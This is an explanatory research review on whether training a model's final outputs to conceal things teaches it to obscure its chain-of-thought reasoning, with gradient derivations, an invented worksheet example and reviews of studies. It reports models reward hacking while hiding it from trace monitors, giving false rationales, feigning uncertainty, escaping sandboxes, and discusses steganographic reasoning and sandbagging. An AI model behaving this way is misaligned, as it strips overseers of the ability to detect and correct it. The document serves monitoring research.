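# Does training a model to obscure its outputs teach it to obscure its reasoning?

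## Reasoning traces, final outputs and what transfer would mean

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This text is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT). The answer or action that follows is its final output, which is normally the only part that users and graders see. AI developers read the traces, or have other models read them, because a trace often contains a shortcut or a bad plan that the final output leaves out.

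Developers train final outputs heavily, and some of that training rewards leaving things unsaid. A model might learn to leave a flaw unmentioned in its answers, or to hide a message in ordinary-looking prose. Because the same network writes both the answers and the reasoning, evasiveness learned in the answers might transfer to the reasoning. If it does, developers could lose the ability to monitor the reasoning even if they never trained on it. Whether it does depends largely on what counts as transfer, which could mean several quite different things.

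### One network, two kinds of text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network takes in everything written so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The procedure stays the same when the model passes from reasoning to answering, and so do the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, write it as two draws from a single model, a trace given the question and then an answer given both. Multiplied together:

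P(trace, output | question) = P(trace | question) × P(output | question, trace)

The trace can affect the output because the network takes it as input while answering, but the formula doesn't require the output to depend on it.

Only a marker separates the reasoning trace from the final output. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a template that puts the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, use labelled channels instead. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the "analysis" channel holds the trace and the "final" channel holds the text for the user. These markers are ordinary tokens, and the model has to learn what kind of text belongs after each.

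It learns this mostly after pretraining (the long first stage of predicting ordinary text), in two kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example responses and adjust the weights to make their tokens more probable. They also choose which tokens to train on. DeepSeek collected thousands of examples with a conversational style of reasoning to teach its model to write traces in that style. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) instead fine-tuned gpt-oss to go straight to the final channel and trained only on the answer token, so the training involved no reasoning trace.

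In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores the model's own attempts at a problem, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) point out that the simplest reinforcement learning update is the supervised update applied to the model's own responses, with each response weighted by its reward.

DeepSeek's version has the model make 16 attempts at each question and weights each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. For example, if four attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt then has a weight of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. For the early model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the tags were in place. This is outcome-based reinforcement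 learning, which rewards the result and does not score the reasoning behind it. During training, the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition called AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer.

Training changed those longer traces even though nobody scored their contents. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, compares such traces to activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. It argues that training shapes both only through what they contribute to a well-scored answer, so a trace may contain things that training punishes in outputs, such as an intention to misbehave.

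### Why developers read traces

A monitor is a person or model that reads traces, outputs or actions to detect misbehaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that using a language model as the monitor is now common. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect some property of a model's behaviour from what the monitor reads. It depends on both the model and the monitor, since a more capable monitor may detect what a weaker one misses.

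Models can state harmful intentions openly in their reasoning traces. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing roughly that. A larger case came in July 2026, when AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, in which the company estimated that a trace monitor it deployed afterwards would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is OpenAI's own and was made in hindsight, but it gives some idea of the warning developers could lose if models learned to obscure their reasoning.

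Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a reasoning trace to be informative. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves upward through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only if the model writes it down as a token. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even on problems they could solve without it. Propensity is the weaker reason, because training might erode it without making the model perform any worse.

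Necessity guarantees that some of the model's working is in the trace, but not that a human can understand it or that the incriminating part is there. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores traces on legibility, which is whether a person can follow them, and coverage, which is whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Five reasoning models averaged above 95% on both measures on hard problems they had solved. These scores describe the models' ordinary behavior, and Emmons and colleagues warn that they cannot replace tests against a model that is trying to evade monitoring.

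More recent evidence is less reassuring. Taylor and colleagues find that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their traces. As rough indicators, it tracks no-CoT capability (what a model can do without writing out its reasoning) and CoT controllability (how often a model meets a stated constraint on its trace while solving a task).

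### Omission, misleading rationales and encoding

Suppose a model is asked to work out a sum on a child's worksheet and copies the answer, 12, which is printed upside down at the foot of the page. If the model's text never mentions the printed answer, that is omission. If the text also includes a calculation ending in 12 that the model didn't use to get the answer, that is a misleading rationale. An example of encoding is a birthday poem in which the first letters of the lines spell the recipient's name, a message that a casual reader will miss. Encoding is called steganography when the text looks ordinary, as the poem does. A cipher that looks like gibberish is also encoding, but it hides only the content of the message, not its existence.

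All three can happen in either kind of text. In the final output, they constitute output-level obfuscation. In the trace, omission and misleading rationales already occur without anyone asking for them. Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its trace 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to use the hint in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Often they gave a false justification for the wrong answer instead. However, these were multiple-choice questions, not hard enough for the models to need their traces, so the omissions did not reduce performance.

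In encoded reasoning, the model uses the trace to reach its answer, but the reader cannot follow it. Liu and colleagues deliberately produced this behavior by fine-tuning a small open model on 5,000 worked examples per task, in which a fixed codebook had replaced the numerals and key words of the reasoning. They then proposed a separate test for each fault, based on how much the probability of the model's answer falls when the trace is changed. Rewording an encoded trace should lower that probability, since the information is in the particular words. Removing a trace should make little difference if it was only a rationale after the fact. A trace can therefore pass one test and fail the other, and a single score for "honesty" would hide the difference.

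### What "transfer" could mean

The claim that obfuscation transfers from outputs to traces might mean that a model trained never to mention the printed answer in its replies also stops mentioning it in its reasoning. This requires no skill, because training has only made the topic less probable everywhere.

Or they might mean that the model can now *shape its trace when asked*. For example, it can still solve a problem when told to avoid a certain word in its reasoning or to reason entirely in lower case. This is closer to a general ability, since the instruction can be one that did not appear in training.

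The most worrying reading is that the model can *carry hidden working inside an innocent trace*. The trace has to read like honest reasoning about the task while also holding the intermediate steps of something else, in a form the network can use later. The birthday poem is a poor guide to how hard this is, because its writer knew the name beforehand and only had to place the letters, whereas a model hiding its working has to compute with the concealed material as well as store it.

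Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others. A model that never mentions a printed answer may still be very bad at avoiding the word "therefore" on request, because the omission is a fixed habit on one subject. Leaving the answer out also doesn't show that the model is hiding reasoning. In Anthropic's experiment, the model may have had little reasoning to hide, since picking the hinted option takes almost none.

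It is just as doubtful that a model able to shape its trace can also hide work in it. In one example from Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), a research note for the evaluation organisation METR, gpt-oss-120b was told to put the word "meow" between the words of its reasoning. The original model considered doing so but never started. After a little fine-tuning on instructions about reasoning, it inserted the word, but its trace no longer contained any coherent reasoning. In another example, a smaller gpt-oss model answered a question on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle without writing "uncertainty". This shows some control, but a reader may still be able to follow the physics without the principle's name. Nishimura-Gasparian writes that the study has not shown that more control over the trace makes a model harder to monitor.

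Conversely, the codebook models of Liu and colleagues learned one rigid scheme from thousands of examples, so their encoded traces are no evidence that they could follow a new instruction about how to reason.

The distinction between capability (what a model can do) and propensity (what it does) applies throughout. Telling a model to keep a word out of its trace gives some evidence of capability, but doesn't show whether the model would do so unprompted. Nishimura-Gasparian notes that a model might also control its trace to serve its own goals, yet do badly when prompted to control it. A low score therefore may not mean that the model lacks the ability. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, warns that a model might also underperform on such tests deliberately. Korbak and colleagues list whether models can deliberately obfuscate their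 reasoning as an open question.

### Why evasiveness might carry over, and why it might not

Training on outputs could transfer to reasoning traces because the model writes both with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Korbak and colleagues give the example of training outputs to score well with a preference model (a model that predicts which answers people will like), which could also put some pressure on the trace. Outcome-based reinforcement learning also affects traces more directly, because the reward for an output raises or lowers the probability of the trace that led to it. Finally, models can reason outside the trace. Schulz observes that blocking a model's trace does not reliably stop it from reasoning in writing, since it can work through the problem in its reply to the user. Habits learned in replies could therefore affect the reasoning written there.

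The marker separating reasoning from output, however, is a reason to doubt transfer. It gives the network a clear sign at every step of which kind of text it is writing, and models are very good at changing their manner on such cues. The same weights will produce a sonnet or a tax form depending on a few words of context. Training can tie evasiveness to the "final" channel as readily as it ties politeness to it. Developers have also spent years making outputs follow instructions, while in a model like DeepSeek-R1-Zero nothing beyond the tags and the correct answer ever constrained the trace. A post by abhayesian on an automated study at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, cites a result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which followed 61.9% of instructions about its output and 2.7% of those about its reasoning. A gap that wide would be hard to explain if skill at shaping outputs transferred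 freely to traces. It is weaker evidence about whether silence transfers, because leaving something out of a trace doesn't require that skill.

Developers sometimes grade the trace as well as the final output, however. When DeepSeek trained the full R1 model, it graded helpfulness on the final summary alone, to limit interference with the reasoning. But it graded harmlessness on the trace and the summary together, and it also rewarded the trace for the share of its words in the intended language. An evasive trace from such a model would prove little about transfer, because grading the trace could itself have caused the evasiveness. A clean test needs a model whose trace was never graded, or at least a comparison between models that differ only in their output training.

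## How a reward on the output can change the reasoning trace

Rewarding or penalizing only a model's final output can also change its reasoning trace. This effect is called spillover.

A reward on the output can spill over into the reasoning trace in two ways. Training can favour traces that tend to come before high-scoring outputs. It can also alter weights that the model uses to write both the trace and the output, so that a change meant for the output also affects the trace. These two effects are fairly separate in the mathematics of reinforcement learning, and a fix for one can leave the other unchanged.

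### Splitting the gradient

Call the prompt x, the trace c and the output y. A model with weights θ writes the trace with probability π(c | x) and then the output with probability π(y | x, c). The reward R(x, y) depends on the prompt and the output, and c appears nowhere in it. Training tries to raise the average reward J, which adds up the reward of every possible attempt, weighted by how likely the model is to make that attempt:

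J = Σ π(c | x) × π(y | x, c) × R(x, y)

To raise J, training needs the gradient ∇J, a list of how fast J would rise with each weight. The reward contains no weights, so only the two probabilities matter. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. That gives

∇J = E[R(x, y) × ∇log π(c | x)] + E[R(x, y) × ∇log π(y | x, c)]

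where E is an average over the attempts the model actually makes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, write the gradient the same way for models trained like DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The left half can be called the trace term and the right half the output term. In the trace term, ∇log π(c | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make trace c more probable. How far to move depends on R(x, y), a score from a grader who never saw c.

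Training software usually applies the same advantage to the reasoning trace and the answer. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes the log-probability of an ordinary attempt as a sum over the tokens of the trace plus a sum over the tokens of the answer, and multiplies the total by the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline such as the group's average. If an attempt has 5,000 tokens of reasoning and 100 tokens of output, all 5,100 get the same advantage, even though the grader read only the output.

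### Reinforcing traces that nobody reads

It helps to average over all the outputs that could follow a given trace. Let V(c) be the average reward of those outputs, and let b be the average reward over all attempts. The trace term then becomes

E[(V(c) − b) × ∇log π(c | x)]

Subtracting b does not change the average update, because probabilities must add up to 1 and training therefore cannot make every trace more probable. Training makes a trace more probable if the outputs that follow it score above average, and less probable if they score below. If every trace led to the same average reward, V(c) would equal b everywhere and the trace term would be zero.

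This is also how reasoning models learn to reason, so developers can't simply remove it. Zhou and colleagues built a training method that uses V(c) almost directly as the reward. The model writes a trace, the software attaches the reference answer from the dataset, and the reward for the trace is the probability the model gives that answer, with no separate judgment of the reasoning. This method raised a small Qwen3 model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 33.3% to 46.9%. Ordinary training, where a verifier checks the model's own answers, raised it to 47.0%.

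There is also a theorem about which traces benefit, from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Say that a fraction k of the model's traces contain correct reasoning. A correct trace leads to a right answer with probability α, an incorrect one with a lower probability β, and the reward checks only the answer. Under DeepSeek's scheme, with a large enough group of attempts, the average advantages are

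correct trace: (1 − k)(α − β) / σ

incorrect trace: −k(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The advantage of a correct trace is always positive and that of an incorrect one always negative, so correct reasoning becomes more common without anyone checking it.

Wen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real model. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, and counted a question as solved only if at least one attempt had both a right answer and correct reasoning. The trained version solved more questions at every number of attempts they tried, up to 1,024. Another language model judged the reasoning, and they spot-checked its judgments by hand, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

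The proof requires only that one kind of trace leads to reward more often than another, so it also applies to properties other than correctness. If silent traces tend to come before better-scored outputs, the same proof shows that training makes silent traces more common.

### An invented example

In the child's worksheet example, the model copies the answer, 12, from the foot of the page. The numbers that follow are invented. The model always gets the sum right, which earns a reward of 1. The developer doesn't want outputs to mention that the answer was printed on the page, so any output that does loses 1.

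A trace is candid if it mentions the printed answer and silent if it doesn't. After a candid trace, the output discloses the printed answer 90% of the time. After a silent trace it does so 20% of the time. The expected rewards are therefore

candid trace: 1 − 0.9 = 0.1

silent trace: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

Let 80% of the traces be candid at the start. A single adjustable number, the candid logit, sets this share: raising it makes candid traces more common. When the share is p, a small increase in the logit raises the share by p(1 − p) times as much. The gradient on the logit is that factor times the difference in expected reward:

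0.8 × 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.8) = −0.112

The gradient is negative, so training lowers the logit. With a learning rate of 1, one step takes the share of candid traces from 80% to 78.1%. If the two disclosure rates stay fixed, silent traces are in the majority after ten steps.

DeepSeek's scheme would produce larger advantages, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is about 0.43 here. If we substitute silent traces for correct ones in Wen and colleagues' formula, the average advantage is +1.31 for a silent trace and −0.33 for a candid one.

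The penalty can change the trace even though the model could earn the full reward of 1 every time by keeping its traces candid and leaving the printed answer out of its output. Training changes the model in small steps, and in this example the trace changes first. If the disclosure rates can change too, each with its own logit and the same learning rate, then after ten steps the share of candid traces falls to 49%, while the disclosure rate after a candid trace falls only from 90% to 80%.

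Other numbers could reverse the order. The pressure on the trace is proportional to the gap between the two disclosure rates. If a model quickly learns to follow a candid trace with an output that doesn't disclose, the gap closes and the pressure to avoid candid traces disappears. The amount of spillover therefore depends partly on whether the model learns this faster than it learns to avoid candid traces, which the formula alone can't determine for a real model.

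The effect also depends on the starting mix of traces. If 99% of the traces had been candid, the gradient would have been only −0.007, and with fixed disclosure rates the candid share would have taken more than 150 steps to fall below half. If the model had never written a silent trace, this kind of selection could not have made silent traces more common. Geodesic's post *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores this sort of dependence, and one of its themes is a "rich-get-richer" dynamic.

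### Candour as a trait under selection

The −0.112 is also the covariance between candour and reward, a measure of how the two vary together. If candid traces are scored 1 and silent traces 0, and the average reward over all attempts is 0.24, the covariance is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.24 = −0.112.

Price's equation, from genetics, predicts how a trait will change in a population from the covariance between the trait and fitness. The post *Price's equation for neural networks* applies it to the training of networks. The analogy helps explain how training can remove a trait that nobody targeted. In the example, the developer objected to a sentence in the output, and candour in the trace happened to be correlated with that sentence, so both became rarer.

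*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 3 December 2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more developed framework of this kind, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It gives a formal, quantitative description of the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers checked it empirically across different training pipelines and models. Discussion of how traits spread still rests mostly on qualitative arguments, and Apollo Research proposes using measurements to compare and test these arguments. The hope is that developers can then find the pressure behind a misaligned trait and address it.

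A reward on the output could plausibly select for traces that omit candid reasoning. If candid traces become rarer, a developer can't tell from the decline alone whether the reward selected against them or whether training on outputs disrupted the trace through shared weights.

### Weights shared with the outputs

The output term changes how probable each output is once the trace is in place. It does so by moving θ, and the model uses θ to write traces too. Let g be the output term. After a small step of size η in the direction of g, the log-probability of a trace c changes by approximately

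η × ∇log π(c | x) · g

The dot stands for a dot product, which measures how much two directions agree. The result is positive if the changes that improve the output also make the trace more probable, and negative if they make the trace less probable. It is zero if the two directions are perpendicular. An exact zero would be surprising in a single network with billions of shared weights, but the result could well be close to zero.

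In the worksheet example, the network might represent the fact that the answer came from the foot of the page as an internal feature, which later layers turn into words. Training can make the output less likely to disclose this fact by weakening the feature itself, which would also make the reasoning trace less likely to disclose it. Training can also weaken only the connection between the feature and the words after the final-output marker, which would leave the trace unchanged. A gradient step changes every weight in proportion to its effect on the reward, so training would probably do some of both.

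*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes high-level features that could play this role. They sit between the model's inputs and the lower-level features that select tokens, and the post mentions a hypothesis that training reinforces them along with the outputs. If that is right, an update against outputs that disclose information could change more than the model's wording. The dot product could still be small for a particular behaviour, even if it is large for others.

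Selection works only on traces that the model already writes sometimes, and only where those traces lead to better scores. Effects through shared weights have neither limit, so they could stop a model from mentioning printed answers in its traces even on tasks where leaving them out doesn't improve the score. Supervised fine-tuning on output tokens alone can change the reasoning only through shared weights, because it doesn't reward or penalise any trace.

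In both cases, the immediate result is a habit of omission. The model in the example mentions one subject less often, but nothing in the calculation implies that it has learned to keep an arbitrary word out of its reasoning on request, let alone to hide its working inside an innocent-looking trace. Training against many different disclosures at once might produce a more general ability, but the gradient calculation doesn't show that it would.

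### Crediting the penalty to the output, or splitting the network

A developer can protect the trace by applying the penalty for disclosure only to the output tokens, while keeping the task reward on the whole attempt so that the model still learns to reason. In the worksheet example, the reward used to update the trace is then 1 whether the trace is candid or silent. The gradient on the candid logit becomes 0.8 × 0.2 × (1 − 1) = 0, so training stops selecting against candour.

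*Latent Thought Credit* (2026) shows that the thinking and the answer can be given separate advantages, although it does this to improve reasoning, in models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. Even with separate advantages, a penalty on the answer updates the weights θ that also produce the thinking, so it can still change the reasoning trace.

Crediting the penalty this way also trains the model to write an output that doesn't match its trace. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a related mismatch in some earlier training methods encourages poor reasoning. In their example, the trace concludes that there are 7 apples, but the methods push the model to give the reference answer, 6. In the worksheet case, the mismatch is deliberate, and the printed answer appears in the trace but not in the output. A developer who monitors traces might accept that because the information is still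 in the trace, but the user is worse off because they see only the output.

The alternative is to use one network for the trace and another for the output. Updates to the output network then can't change the trace network, because the two share no weights. However, if the trace network still trains on the full reward, including the penalty, selection continues as before. This happened in the invented example, where the candid logit and the disclosure rates were separate numbers, yet the gradient on the candid logit was still −0.112.

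Applying the penalty only to output tokens prevents it from selecting for particular reasoning traces, but the same weights still produce both the trace and the output, so training the output can change the trace. Using separate networks for the two removes the shared weights but still allows selection. A developer would need both measures to keep the penalty from affecting the trace at all.

Developers can also separate weights within a single network. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) describes a method for countering reward hacking, which is when a model earns a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. When a monitor flags an attempt, the method confines the resulting update to a set of extra parameters, which the developer can delete afterwards. In tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, deleting these parameters reduced or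 stopped the unwanted behaviour and kept the improvement on the intended tasks. To protect a reasoning trace, developers would have to adapt the method to sort updates by the kind of text instead of by attempt.

### What could block transfer

None of this means that spillover has to be large. Two things could hold it back even in one network with an ordinary reward.

One factor is the marker between the trace and the final output. If the model learns to withhold information only after that marker, the dot product above will be close to zero and the shared weights will do little harm.

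The penalties fit two rules equally well, "don't mention the printed answer in the output" and "don't mention the printed answer", because every penalised disclosure comes after the marker and the grader never scores mentions in the trace. Which rule the model learns may depend on whether the marker or the forbidden topic stands out more. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drove how their behaviour generalised. They didn't study reasoning traces, but their finding gives some reason to think that a prominent marker would make the model more likely to learn the narrower rule, and a very distinctive forbidden topic would make it more likely to learn the broader one.

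The marker between the reasoning trace and the output does not stop the reward from selecting among traces, however well the network tells the two apart, because the trace term acts directly on the trace tokens. A model could keep completely separate habits for its reasoning and still learn to leave the obscured information out of its traces, if traces that omit it earn more reward.

A task that needs the candid content can stop selection for silent traces. So far, the model has solved the sum every time, whatever its trace contained. Suppose instead that it succeeds only a fraction s of the time after a silent trace. The expected reward of a silent trace then drops to s − 0.2, while that of a candid trace stays at 0.1. Training favours candid traces only if s is below 0.3, which means the model would have to fail more than 70% of the time after a silent trace.

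Reducing the penalty for disclosure from 1 to 0.25 changes this a great deal. A candid trace then scores 0.775 and a silent one s − 0.05, so the candid trace scores higher whenever s is below 0.825. In general, the candid trace scores higher when silence lowers task success by more than the penalty times the difference in disclosure rates. A difficult task and a mild penalty therefore both help keep the trace candid.

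But to complete a task, a model only has to keep the information the task requires in its reasoning trace. To answer the worksheet, it needs the number 12, but it doesn't need to write down where the 12 came from. A model might also write the necessary information in a form that a reader can't recognise, which would let it complete the task and avoid the penalty.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports an experiment on whether training leads a model to hide its reasoning. The model reasoned about two questions in turn. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for answering the second question correctly and penalised it for the share of its reasoning that it spent on that question. The model could have increased its reward by hiding work on the second question inside its reasoning about the first. With a monitor in place, it instead padded its reasoning about the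 first question, which also lowered the share. Accuracy on the second question fell when the researchers deleted the reasoning about that question, but not when they deleted the reasoning about the first, so the reasoning the model needed was still visible where it belonged.

This is mildly encouraging, although the model could score so easily by padding that it had little need for a more sophisticated method. In a different set-up with only one question, the model did use words like "wait" and "however" to encode some surface-level information for itself.

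The protection may also weaken during training. Liu and colleagues point out that training rewards correct answers whether or not they depend on the trace. If a model gets better at solving tasks without a chain of thought, it can solve more of them without writing down the revealing part, and s rises towards 1, the value it had from the start for the worksheet.

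## Experiments that penalise only the output

Real models have shown spillover too, at least on tasks they can do without written reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Avoid the Most Forbidden Technique?*, a post from May 2025, predicted it. In the post's example, a model penalised for writing the number 5 in its outputs would also come to avoid 5 in its reasoning, even in sums where writing it would help, because the same network writes both. According to a footnote in the post, researchers later found that penalising a phrase in a model's ordinary output does make it disappear from its reasoning, and that using separate models for the two helps reduce the effect.

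A model that stops writing one phrase may have learned only to avoid that phrase. *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks* (Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the omission extends to tasks outside the training set.

### Rewarding a shortcut and penalising its mention

They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions in which the prompt leaked information about which answer would score well. The system prompt told the model to ignore the leak, but the reward went to answers that used it. There were four core tasks:

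- exam questions with leaked grader scores that favoured a wrong answer
- factual questions where the user first stated a belief, and agreeing earned the reward
- a choice between pieces of code, where the reward went to a faulty one that passed a narrow set of leaked tests
- dilemmas where the reward went to a morally corrupt option that benefited the user

The model wrote a trace, then a summary for the user and an answer. It earned reward for picking the favoured answer and for format. A second language model, the overseer, imposed a penalty if the text it judged revealed the reward hacking. This penalty applied to the trace in some runs and only to the summary in others.

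The format reward in the summary runs took the trace's length into account, although Mitrani and colleagues describe these runs as putting no pressure on the trace at all. The runs put no pressure on what the trace said. A length target has nothing to do with leaked answers, so it probably isn't why the model stopped mentioning them.

Each run trained a model on three of the four core tasks, plus 800 ordinary exam questions to keep its general behaviour steady. The researchers tested the model on the fourth task, and rotated which task they left out. They also tested every model on medical sycophancy, a task none had trained on, in which the user states a false and dangerous medical belief and the model can agree with it or correct it.

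The main measurements were how often the model reward hacked and how often a monitor reading the trace flagged it. If a model hacks often but is rarely flagged, its trace no longer reveals the hacking.

### What happened on the held-out tasks

When the penalty applied to the trace, the models hacked at close to the maximum rate on the training tasks, and the trace monitor flagged almost nothing. The models kept hacking on the held-out core task and the medical questions, and the monitor still detected almost none of it.

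Penalising only the summary produced the same pattern. As training went on, Qwen3-4B hacked more on the held-out tasks without mentioning the hacking in its trace. In one medical example, the model professed confusion in its trace about basic first aid for a burn, then agreed with the user, who favoured essential oils, instead of recommending the correct treatment.

This doesn't show that penalising the output is as powerful as penalising the trace. Mitrani and colleagues made the summary penalty stricter than the trace penalty because developers usually put more pressure on final outputs than on reasoning. That is sensible for imitating real training, but it means the two conditions differ in severity as well as in target. A fair comparison would need the same overseer, instructions and penalty size for both texts.

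The results also varied between runs. Mitrani and colleagues trained with four random seeds, and their main graphs for both conditions show the clearest examples of unwanted generalisation. This is a reasonable way to show that such generalisation can happen, but a poor guide to how often it does. If each run had only a 20% chance of generalising clearly, there would still be a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that at least one of four runs would do so.

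In training, special tags had marked off the leaked information, so the models might have learned a rule about tags. To check this, the researchers rewrote the held-out questions with the leak in ordinary prose. The obfuscation persisted but was weaker. The graphs for this check show only Qwen3-8B trained with the trace penalty. In them, the obfuscation carried over when the held-out task was code selection or leaked scores, but not when it was factual sycophancy, and the results diverged for the corrupt option. So the models had learned something about the content of the leak as well as the tags, but not reliably.

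The medical test is also closer to training than it sounds. In three of the four rotations, the model had already trained on agreeing with users' false beliefs about facts, so only the medical subject and the stakes were new.

The penalty may not explain all of the silence. In Anthropic's experiment with hints, the models rarely mentioned the hint even though they weren't penalised for doing so. Every run that Mitrani and colleagues describe had a penalty on either the output or the reasoning. A third set of runs, with the same task reward and no penalty, would show how much of the silence comes from the penalty.

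Mitrani and colleagues consider their results consistent with both ways an output reward can affect the trace: selection among traces and shared weights. The held-out tasks can't distinguish between the two, because selection could have made the traces silent on the training tasks and that silence could then have generalised to the held-out ones.

### Omission, false excuses or hidden working

In some silent traces, the model feigned so much uncertainty that the hacking answer looked like a lucky guess. Others consisted of sentences that had little to do with the question, such as remarks about the prompt's grammar. A third group read like normal reasoning about the problem but consistently ended at the answer the leak favoured.

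Feigned uncertainty is a misleading rationale, and the empty remarks are closer to plain omission. The normal-looking traces are harder to classify. They could be omission with some filler, a false argument for an answer the model had already picked, or, in principle, text that hides reasoning the model needed.

Hidden working is by far the least likely, because the tasks did not need written reasoning. The prompt leaked the information and the model only had to use it. Mitrani and colleagues acknowledge this and point to earlier evidence that obfuscation is less frequent when the misbehaviour depends on the reasoning trace. These models could leave things out of their reasoning with almost no effect on how well they did the task, so the experiment was about as favourable to spillover as it could be.

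Three changes to the experiment would help to show what a model had learned. The first is to move the leak so that it favours a different option. On a four-option question, a model that is really guessing will match the leak a quarter of the time. If it matches ten out of ten, the odds of that happening by luck are about one in a million, and the professed uncertainty is false. The second is to make the model answer with no trace at all, and the third is to reword the trace while keeping its meaning, as in the tests for encoded reasoning that Liu and colleagues proposed. The expected results are roughly these:

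| What the model learned | Leak favours another option | No trace | Reworded trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| To omit the leak | Answer follows the leak | Hacking continues | Hacking continues |
| To give a false rationale | Answer follows the leak, with a new excuse | Hacking continues | Hacking continues |
| To hide working in the wording | Answer follows the leak | Hacking drops | Hacking drops |

The table applies only if the model can still write a valid trace, which researchers should check. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning can improve a model's performance on a subject while suppressing its ability to write valid reasoning traces. A monitor would flag fewer hacks in such a model simply because there was less reasoning to read. Fine-tuning on the response alone preserved valid traces and still improved performance in chemistry. This is some evidence that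 output training need not badly damage the trace through shared weights, although a valid trace can still leave out what a monitor is looking for.

The most informative change would be to make the shortcut harder to use. For example, the leak could be a clue that takes several steps of arithmetic to turn into an answer, too many for the model to do without writing them down. A model trained with the summary penalty could then give up the shortcut, or use it openly in the trace and leave it out of the summary. Either result would be good for monitoring. If the model kept using the shortcut but the steps didn't appear anywhere, hidden reasoning would be a serious possibility.

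Until someone runs that experiment, the best interpretation of the result is that the model learned not to mention a certain kind of cheating, and sometimes to give a false excuse. This is already a problem for a developer who relies on a monitor to catch admissions. But a monitor with broader instructions might flag the excuses, since a model with extensive medical knowledge should not be confused about a burn. A trace that looks fine by itself may also stand out when compared with a hundred similar traces that all end at the leaked answer.

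### Training models to hide messages in their outputs

Leaving information out is easier than steganography, which means hiding messages in text. A brief search found no study that trains a model to hide messages in its outputs and then tests whether it hides anything in its reasoning trace.

The nearest experiment is in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026), which studied only outputs, with the model's thinking switched off. Models have so little control over their reasoning traces that a failure to use steganography there might reflect poor control rather than the difficulty of steganography. Studying outputs avoids that problem, but the study therefore doesn't measure transfer from outputs to reasoning.

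It does measure how far one kind of hiding leads to another within the same kind of text. In *steganographic messaging*, the model hides values from the prompt in an innocent-looking answer to an unrelated question. *Encoded reasoning* here means illegible working that isn't disguised as innocent text. *Steganographic reasoning* combines the two: the model does the calculation inside the innocent-looking answer. Only this last skill would let a model hide its working from a monitor while still writing it down.

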